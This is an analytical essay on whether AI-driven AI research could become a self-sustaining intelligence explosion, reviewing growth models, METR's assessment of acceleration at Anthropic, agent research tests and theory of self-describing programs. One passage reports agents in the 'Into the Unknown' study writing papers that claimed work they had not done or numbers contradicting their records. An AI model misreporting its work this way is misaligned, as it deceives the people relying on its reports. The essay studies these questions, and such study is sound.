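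With those two factors at 1 and 6.5, the research response has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Anthropic would meet the condition if replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

There is hardly any direct evidence on the research response, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. By 2026, Anthropic staff estimated in a company survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is roughly 4. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

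The product is therefore 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. Suppose a new method makes training 10% more efficient. The next model scores about 0.6 points higher, which makes research about 5.6% more productive. That eventually makes training about another 5.6% more efficient. The next two turns of the loop add about 3.3% and 2%. Each gain is a little over half the size of the one before, and if the loop continues, all the gains together approach about 2.4 times the first.

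On this estimate, AI progress in 2026 doesn't sustain its own acceleration, but the loop does amplify the effect of adding people and chips. If the estimated values stayed constant while companies kept hiring people and buying chips at a steady rate, then by the same equations algorithmic progress would eventually run about 2.4 times as fast as it would without the loop. People inside a laboratory might find it hard to distinguish this speedup from the beginning of an intelligence explosion.

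### How far the estimate could be wrong

Cunningham and colleagues warn that the research response is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their 9% is an average over 16 points, so it would not show such a rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

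Other evidence also suggests an upward trend. In a test of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) thinks AI systems could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months, and that automating the research would then compress an enormous amount of progress into one year. If he is right, we can't predict much about the next few models from an average over past ones.

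The fourfold gain is probably too high a starting figure. Cunningham and colleagues consider it "very likely to be an overestimate", since staff were judging their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains would put the research response at about 2% to 4% and the product at about 0.14 to 0.29. Even engineers working four times as fast would speed up a research project less than fourfold if they had to wait just as long for experiments to finish.

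The gains could also run out as companies spend more on AI workers. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible. Human contributors' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. AI agents found their first improvements far more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars in a run. Cunningham and a colleague compare this to apple-picking, with the agents quickly taking the fruit that is easiest to reach. The agents' results come from a single run in mid-2026 and may not apply to later models, but they suggest that a million AI workers might not find a million times as many improvements as one.

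The return to research matters as much as the research response, and estimates of it vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold growth a year for the whole process of building a model. Using that estimate and changing nothing else would raise the product to about 1.2, above the threshold. The rate that Chan and colleagues adopt, a doubling every four and a half months, would give just under 1.

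That substitution is a little unfair, because the two growth rates have to come from the same period. If efficiency has been growing faster lately, so has research effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. A company that gets faster progress by putting in much more effort hasn't necessarily improved its return on that effort. Still, the conclusion isn't firm, because changing one uncertain input moves it from "well below" to "above".

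Even a product above 1 might not stay there. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI made that process free, the total cost would fall by half and then stop falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt", and they think AI will very likely help with some parts of model training more than others. AI could also improve rapidly at algorithms and other work whose answers are easy to check, while its broader abilities lag behind.

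In other ways, the calculation is too pessimistic. It leaves out the revenue from more capable AI, which can pay for more chips and data. It also leaves out the workforce effect in Eth and Davidson's model, where more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI workers. Either effect could push the loop over the threshold even if the three factors alone fell short, though the NanoGPT result suggests that the workforce effect was weak in mid-2026.

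### Naam's larger shortfall

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He uses the same model as Cunningham and colleagues, whose figures of 9% and 15% imply that the loop needs to be only 1.7 times stronger.

The gap is not necessarily a contradiction. A shortfall of 5 to 10 times means a product between 0.1 and 0.2, which the model can produce with the threshold still at 15%. Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the research response, which multiplies two numbers and uses a laboratory's spending instead of its engineers' opinions.

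Two numbers help estimate how much each improvement adds to the next. The first is how much a better AI worker is worth compared with more workers of the same kind. Older estimates imply that one more point of capability is worth roughly 16% to 35% more AI workers, which corresponds to a factor of 0.15 to 0.3 in the model. The second is the share of research spending that goes to running AI workers. A company that spends sensibly divides its budget according to what each input contributes, so a small share suggests that AI workers contribute little.

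No laboratory publishes that share. If it were a tenth, the research response would be 1.5% to 3% per point, and multiplying by 6.5 would give a product of about 0.1 to 0.2, which matches Naam's range. The 9% figure assumes the engineers' fourfold gain is real. Cunningham and colleagues don't believe it is, but they used it as a generous case to show that the loop falls short even then. Naam's range follows from a much less generous view of what AI contributes now.

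Estimates based on spending can go out of date quickly, as OpenAI's 100-fold rise shows. At the higher value of 0.3, the loop would reach the threshold once AI workers accounted for about half of research spending. At the lower value, the loop would fall just short even if they accounted for all of it.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's other reasons for doubt. AI can still automate only short pieces of research, diminishing returns mean that each gain in capability should add less speed than the last, and faster progress will require exponentially more money and compute. Smith also cites Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

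Naam's remaining argument, that there was no sign of acceleration, has held up less well. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had made two years' worth of progress in one, mostly because of AI, although Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted its most useful evidence. This kind of acceleration doesn't refute Naam's main claim, because a loop with a product of 0.5 would eventually double the pace of algorithmic progress and still fall well short of sustaining itself. But it is hard to reconcile with a product of 0.1 or 0.2, which could raise the pace by at most a quarter. Naam said that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

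### Very fast growth that never becomes infinite

The growth equations assume that every improvement feeds back instantly. In practice, someone has to find the improvement, train a new model and put it to work before the next round can begin. Ord argues that modellers have neglected this delay, the generation time, and that singular growth depends more on it than on the size of the improvements.

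When r = 2, capability grows at a rate equal to its own square. If it starts at 1 and feedback is instant, it becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the same rule is applied only once a year, each new generation adds the square of the current capability. Capability is then 2 after one year, followed by 6, 42 and 1,806, and it passes 3 million after five years. This growth is faster than any exponential, but capability never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date and each round adds a finite amount.

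Infinite capability at a finite date therefore requires infinitely many rounds before that date. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the ancient paradox about completing infinitely many steps. Generation times of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on would meet it, because they add up to one year. Generation times of one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on shrink towards zero too slowly, so their sum grows without limit. The only other requirement is that capability has no ceiling.

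Bigger improvements can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. But if those times shrink fast enough, the improvements can be tiny and even get smaller, as long as their total grows without limit.

Solomonoff's doublings meet the Zeno condition because each doubling of computing speed halves the time that the next one takes. They no longer meet it if making a new chip takes some minimum time. Suppose that minimum is three months. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months, and three months each from then on. Ten doublings take five and a quarter years, instead of just under four with continued halving. The minimum keeps computing speed from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it delays a thousandfold increase by only about fifteen months.

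Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time between generations. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips can take decades, and designing a better training run takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are a small part of an AI system's research ability, so he expects such quick loops to run out of improvements soon.

He sketches a plausible course in which every round improves capability by the same proportion. At first, people do the research and growth is exponential at human speed. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, the acceleration ends and growth is exponential again, at a much faster rate than before. This happens well before capability levels off at some ceiling.

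This also makes an explosion harder to recognise while it is happening. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after is not singular, though many people would think it was, and a year of that pattern would multiply capability by about 300. Ord adds that we can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth by measuring the feedback over a limited range, because singular growth depends on how the feedback behaves as capability keeps rising. A product of 0.59 in 2026 is therefore limited evidence against an explosion, and a product of 1.1 next year would be limited evidence for one. He suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times.

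An intelligence explosion requires far less than singular growth. Chan and colleagues require only that years of progress happen in months. Ord observes that if AI made research ten times faster and never sped it up again, the world would still get a decade of progress at the human-only rate every year.

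## Whether human level is the threshold

Human level has no special role in the growth equations. In principle, the feedback from AI to AI research could become strong enough to sustain itself at any level of ability. If human level is the threshold, no intelligence explosion can start before AI reaches it, and one will start once AI does. But people put the threshold in at least four different places.

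### Four places to draw the line

One candidate for the threshold is average human ability at every intellectual task. Loosemore and Goertzel excluded it because an average person can't do AI research. But real AI systems have very uneven abilities, so by the time a system's weakest ability reached the human average, its strongest would probably be far beyond anyone's. Such a system might well start an intelligence explosion, but mostly because of its strongest abilities. Average ability at every task isn't necessary, since AI research doesn't require skills such as comforting a friend.

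Loosemore and Goertzel set a much higher threshold, the ability of the best AI researchers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a version of it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a company has a "Superhuman AI Researcher" if it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on the automated ones than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. This is a better test than comparing one AI with the best human researcher, because the company would weigh the AI's cost, speed and number of copies as well as its skill.

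A company with such a system would certainly speed up, but diminishing returns could still wear the gain away, so the system isn't strictly sufficient. It isn't clearly necessary either. METR (2026) made a related point in May, that the argument in one of Anthropic's risk reports left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

Yudkowsky's seed AI needs to be strong only at AI research and can be bad at everything else. A seed AI can start recursive self-improvement by definition. It is an open question how good it must be at AI research, and at which parts of it. AI research includes writing code, running experiments, choosing questions and noticing when an idea has failed, and a system can be excellent at some of these and bad at others.

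A system that optimises code better than any human but chooses research questions badly could make today's training methods much cheaper. It could also test other people's ideas quickly, which is valuable as long as they have good ones. One commenter on a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, described this pattern in product development, where a team could test more ideas at lower cost but good ideas came up about as often as before. On its own, the system would probably keep refining the same methods until there was little more to gain. It could try nearly everything if experiments were cheap enough, but some AI ideas can only be proven in large training runs, and nobody can afford thousands of those.

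In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a different threshold, the "crossover", beyond which most of a system's improvement comes from its own work rather than from people's. The crossover depends on the AI's share of the improvement rather than its level of skill, and that share can rise without the AI getting any better. If all of a laboratory's human researchers resigned, its AI would pass the crossover even though progress slowed down. An explosion driven by AI has to pass the crossover at some stage, almost by definition, but passing it doesn't necessarily cause one. The share is also hard to measure. When a person chooses the question and a machine runs the experiment, the result depends on both, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit.

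### An explosion without full automation

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) replaces a threshold level of ability with two growth rates, those of AI's capability and its efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output per unit of inference compute on those tasks, which rises when AI does them better or with less compute. An explosion, by which Tadepalli means self-sustaining acceleration, needs both capability and efficiency to grow fast enough.

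Simpler models add all researchers, human and artificial, into one total, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In his own model, people have to do whatever AI can't, however many AI workers there are.

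If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything else back. If only capability improves, AI can take on more kinds of task, but the same chips have to cover all of them. The automated workforce doesn't grow, while ideas keep getting harder to find. Tadepalli expresses the two conditions as returns, each of which must be above 1:

efficiency return = λη / β

capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

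As in Jones's equation, λ accounts for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. When the level of AI technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ percent. σ describes how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another, from not at all when σ is 0 to a large extent as it approaches 1.

An explosion doesn't require full automation. In the model, the share of work that only humans can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and people can concentrate on what remains. Suppose AI can do 90% of the work and has unlimited compute. If extra work on one task can't make up for less on another, people spend all their time on the remaining tenth, and total research output is ten times what they could produce alone. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, the elasticity of substitution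 between tasks, output is about 370 times as high. If AI can do 99% of the work, output is 100 times as high without substitution and about 134,000 times as high with σ at 0.61. These multiples are upper limits because they assume unlimited compute. An explosion needs the limit to keep rising and enough automated labour to push output towards it.

A brilliant code optimiser that could never choose research questions would hit the ceiling. If choosing questions made up a tenth of research, output could rise at most 10-fold or 370-fold, however good the code became. That would be an enormous speed-up, but for research to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep taking over parts of the choosing.

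Tadepalli estimates both returns from recent data. He puts AI efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year and the growth of research staff at leading laboratories at about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling the loop requires. This corresponds to an efficiency return of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

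Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when an AI system has a 50% chance of completing it. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to better software and the rest to more training compute. From the spread of task lengths in METR's test, he infers that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He estimates the capability return at 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

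Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range that covers the published evidence. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1. In another 37%, capability grew fast enough but efficiency didn't. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to estimate one. The largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress ended in an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

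The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, and a shortage of it could stop an explosion even if both returns are above 1. The capability return of 3.45 is also less reliable than its size suggests, because it assumes that tasks differ only in length, and therefore that a system that can do four-hour tasks can do every task of that length. But choosing a good research question may take only an afternoon, and a system that can handle a month of engineering may still choose badly. If AI research contains many tasks like that, 3.45 is too high, and efficiency may not be the main bottleneck.

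### Measurements from inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude leads, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to help the public follow how far AI is building its own next version. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and about 26% in August, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

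To get these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Tadepalli adds that Anthropic weighted the categories by staff time but published neither the task list nor the individual ratings.

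Claude was therefore grading its own share of the work, and outsiders can't check the grades. Part of the steep rise may also come from the rating scale. Because so much of the work was already rated as collaboration, a moderate improvement could move many tasks up to "led" at about the same time. Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude made 26% of the work instantaneous and didn't affect the rest, research would go only about a third faster.

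METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its staff spent August 12 to October 29 at the company, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method and findings.

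The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes further progress harder to measure.

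Much of the case depends on models that the public has never used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out the reading that the pace changed only in a single jump at Claude Mythos. The released models alone, he notes, could be read that way.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably played a part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Its reasons for the 80% estimate are not public. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR reports that it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect information that could speed up other developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress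 and details of bottlenecks, which one would need to work out whether the loop can sustain itself.

AI's share of total progress is smaller than its 80% share of the acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, and the earlier pace owed little to AI, then AI accounts for about 0.8 out of 2, or 40%. By this rough count, Anthropic was just short of Bostrom's crossover in October, since AI contributed less than half of the progress. If the pace had instead risen to 3, AI's share would be 53%, and the company would be just past the crossover. Work at Anthropic would hardly have felt different there, which is a good reason not to treat the crossover as a trigger.

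The assessment is stronger evidence about whether AI can match top researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". If METR's speed estimate is right, AI can speed up research substantially without matching the best researchers. It is harder to say whether AI has to match them before an intelligence explosion can start.

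Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. In August, it reported a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic expressed more doubt in a confidential version of that report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

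### Why a doubled pace leaves the question open

One of the formal thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy doesn't mention human level. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already reached this threshold.

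But the pace can double even if the loop can't sustain itself, as the model from Cunningham and colleagues shows. METR compared the average pace in one period with the average in another, and we can't tell from a single ratio whether the pace rose once or has begun to accelerate continuously. The pace in 2027 will be much more informative.

Anthropic also kept adding people and chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training compute was still growing. Nobody knows whether progress would keep speeding up if that growth stopped, because no leading company has tried it.

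Cotra's calculation suggests that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling research labour. Capability depends on both training compute and better methods. If each accounts for half of progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. Researchers also need experiments to test their methods. If labour and experimental compute matter about equally, the speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times.

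Even that wouldn't hold the new pace for long, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. AI would have to help more and more to keep progress at double speed. Cotra guesses that AI's help is now worth around ten times the researchers' unaided labour, which she compares to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times.

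She expects the speed-up to keep growing as AI improves, and calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But by her reasoning, if the help from AI stopped growing at ten times, ideas would still get harder to find, and progress would drift back towards its old rate. Continued acceleration therefore depends on whether each new model increases the help by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts against an early stall, but the public can't judge by how much, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

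### Agents with researchers' own unpublished questions

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. Salvaggio objects that companies train models specifically on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so progress on those tasks doesn't imply progress on the other work self-improvement requires. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested some of that other work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

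In one experiment, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about how the personas that language models take on are structured and controlled. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, access to the web and rented chips for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

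Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, except for one software bug that the researchers had to fix. Their opening hypotheses were also sensible and resembled the authors' early ideas.

The agents tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave up too quickly when the hypotheses ran into trouble. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and, with 110 hours left before the original deadline, decided to write a paper about why nothing worked. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the human paper on that question, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no useful signal exists.

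AI reviewers built into the agents' set-up rejected every draft and raised many of the same problems as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over. They also ignored page limits, lost track of time and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the budget in about two days but otherwise failed in much the same way.

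Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their co-authors for predictions. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections were not very surprising. The engineering was more surprising, because nine of the eleven co-authors who answered a question about it had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

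These agents closely resemble the excellent engineer with poor research judgement, but two papers are too few to show how common the pattern is. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and had already answered the question in their own way. Some of the lead researchers also openly acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Anthropic's strongest model at the time wasn't available for the test, and companies have since released stronger models.

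A larger uncertainty is how much AI progress requires open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended and how much consists of raising a well-defined score. If most of it is raising scores, agents with poor judgement could advance AI considerably. The paper's results are compatible with METR's, because a laboratory where people choose the questions and AI does the engineering could double its pace with agents that would fail badly on their own.

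Agents had similar trouble in other sciences. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for follow-up studies, in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry, and the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote fifteen papers each. None of the 135 met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent hadn't done or numbers that contradicted its records. Kirgis and colleagues had found no such misreporting in their agents' final papers, so dishonesty doesn't seem unavoidable, but poor judgement has been harder to eliminate.

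### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project nevertheless expects AI to reach the top-researcher threshold soon. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Until November 10, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. On that date, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that one would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

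The METR assessment was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. They had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive earlier forecast. They also infer, as Cunningham and colleagues had suspected, that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently added more to research speed than the one before.

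Several methods give broadly similar dates. Extending Anthropic's automation figures gives late 2027, and extending staff-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. But these methods aren't independent, because they rely heavily on METR's estimate and on Anthropic's reports about itself. An error in either would affect several of them.

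The February date also depends on a generous estimate of AI's research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments worth pursuing. In the median run of the restricted model, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested that summer were far below that level. Anthropic's internal models may be much better, but the evidence that could show this is not public. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, which would be a fairly direct check.

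## What it means for an AI to understand its own design

Even an AI with excellent research judgement might fail Loosemore and Goertzel's test, because they insisted that it must also understand its own design. That requirement could mean at least three things, some far harder to achieve than others.

An AI might have a complete copy of itself, meaning the file of weights and the code that runs it. This requires only permission to read the right files, and the AI could have the copy without understanding any of it. It might know the training code, data and architecture (the layout of the neural network) used to make it, and how changing any of these tends to change the result. Or it might understand its weights well enough to explain which calculations they carry out and how those calculations produce its abilities.

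Researchers at AI companies know the recipes of their models but don't understand the weights. On the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's site for research on the insides of language models, the company's researchers write that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Researchers have therefore improved models so far by changing the recipes, which they also understand only partly. They often know from testing that a change to the training code helps, but can't explain why.

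Loosemore and Goertzel's argument applies only to the training recipe, because it depends on some people understanding the design, and no person fully understands the weights.

### A program that contains itself

According to an old objection, no system can contain a complete model of itself. The model would have to include a model of the model, which would need another one inside it, and so on without end. If that were right, an AI could never hold a full description of the thing it was trying to improve. But it is wrong, and one line in the programming language Python is enough to refute it:

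```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

When a computer runs this line, it prints an exact copy of the line. The text in quotation marks is a template for the whole program, with a gap, written %r, for the template itself. The final instruction fills the gap with the template, turns the doubled percent sign into a single one, and prints the result. The program doesn't need an endless series of models because it uses the same text both as a pattern to fill in and as material to copy. Programmers call a program like this a quine.

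Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use a quine to introduce a much more general result, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Let f be any mechanical rule that turns the text of one program into the text of another. By Kleene's second recursion theorem, there is always some program e for which

φ_e ≃ φ_f(e)

Here φ_e is the function that program e computes, and ≃ means that both sides give the same output for every input. So e behaves exactly like the program that f makes from e's own text. This means that for anything a program can do with the text of other programs, there is a program that does the same with its own text. For example, if f turns any text x into the program "print x", then e prints itself. If f turns x into "count the letters in x", e counts its own letters.

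If f turns x into "simulate x for a fixed number of steps", then e simulates itself. The limit on steps is necessary because some programs never stop. Simulating a step also takes at least one step, so a program can't use this method to learn the outcome of its own run before the run ends.

### Von Neumann's threshold

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann tried to explain how a machine could build another machine as complex as itself. Factories make things simpler than themselves, but animals have offspring as complex as their parents. His solution uses a description in the same two ways.

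Von Neumann's imaginary machine floats among a practically unlimited supply of spare parts. It has a constructor that can build anything from a blueprint, a copier that duplicates blueprints without interpreting them, a controller that runs both, and a blueprint of these three parts. The controller has the copier make two copies of the blueprint. The constructor then uses one copy to build a new machine, and the controller attaches the other copy to it. The new machine can now reproduce in the same way.

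Von Neumann inferred a threshold from this. "There is a minimum number of parts below which complication is degenerative", he wrote, meaning that each machine makes a simpler one. Above the threshold, machines could make others more complex than themselves, and the process could "become explosive".

This threshold concerns copying rather than intelligence, so it differs from Good's intelligence explosion despite the resemblance. A machine just above it could make identical copies forever. Improvement requires a change to the blueprint. A random change that damages the constructor, the copier or the controller usually ends the line, but a change to an additional part passes to the offspring, and selection can then favour the useful changes. A machine with a full description of itself can therefore evolve, but it still cannot predict which changes would be improvements.

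### Having a description without knowing what to change

A quine can reproduce its own source code exactly but can't shorten it. A complete description doesn't guarantee understanding of far more complicated things either. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves, who wrote that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how everything works together.

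Rice's theorem, a standard result about computation, implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether a given change would improve its behaviour. The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from judging particular changes, or from running both versions for an hour and comparing the results.

In 2007, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a design, the Gödel machine, that would not need such trials. One part of the machine carries on with its ordinary task while another searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's code, hardware, surroundings and goal. If the machine finds a proof that a rewrite would serve the goal better than continuing to search, it makes the rewrite, which may alter any part of the machine, including the proof search itself. Because each proof has to take into account what further searching might find,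 the machine doesn't make a small improvement that would provably prevent a larger one.

Almost no useful change meets the condition for this guarantee. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. Their example is a testing tool that helps one coding agent and confuses another, depending on how the underlying model was trained. A stronger theorem prover would not help much, because nobody can write down axioms that imply a given training run will produce a better model.

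An AI that relies on proof faces a further difficulty in building a successor that reasons the way it does. Suppose the AI acts only on what it can prove within some formal system. Before switching on a successor that uses the same system, it would try to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" can already prove P. The AI can therefore confirm only conclusions it can reach without the successor, and can't show that the successor's reasoning is reliable in general. It could instead trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation would reason less powerfully than the last. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, in 2013.

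The obstacle matters to anyone who hopes to prove in advance that a line of AI systems will stay safe, but it doesn't prevent the systems from improving. AI companies have never proved a model trustworthy before using it to help build the next one. Partial workarounds also exist, such as reasoning with probabilities instead of certainties.

### Introspection as a requirement

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang think that von Neumann's threshold has a counterpart for self-improving AI. They describe a program that simulates itself for a limited time, evaluates the result, rewrites its own code and hands over to the new version. They prove that such a program can reach any program text through some finite series of rewrites. They also prove, conversely, that a self-contained program that can deliberately change every part of itself must have a working body, a description of that body and a means of reading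 the description. They conclude that introspection, which they define as a system's capacity to simulate and evaluate its own operation, is a "candidate necessary condition" for complete autonomous self-improvement.

Much depends on the words "self-contained" and "complete". In an AI laboratory, the weights, training code and tests are on servers outside the model. An AI that helps to train a successor can use them without containing a description of itself, and it doesn't have to be able to change everything. The recursive self-improvement that economists model would count as incomplete by this standard, but it could still be very fast.

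The ability to reach any program is also less useful than it sounds. One of the supporting proofs uses a program that goes through all possible texts in order of length and accepts each one regardless of quality. It would reach a brilliant design only after an enormous number of useless ones, and would then move on to the next text.

Their review of experiments on language models is more informative about present-day AI. Larger models are better at judging whether they know an answer. One team found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour, which suggests that the first had some information about itself that the examples didn't provide. Another team compared 21 models and found no such advantage when models reported their own grammar judgements. Models can often recognise their own writing, though they also tend to prefer it.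 When a model revises its reasoning without outside feedback, it usually stops improving after a few rounds and sometimes makes its answers worse.

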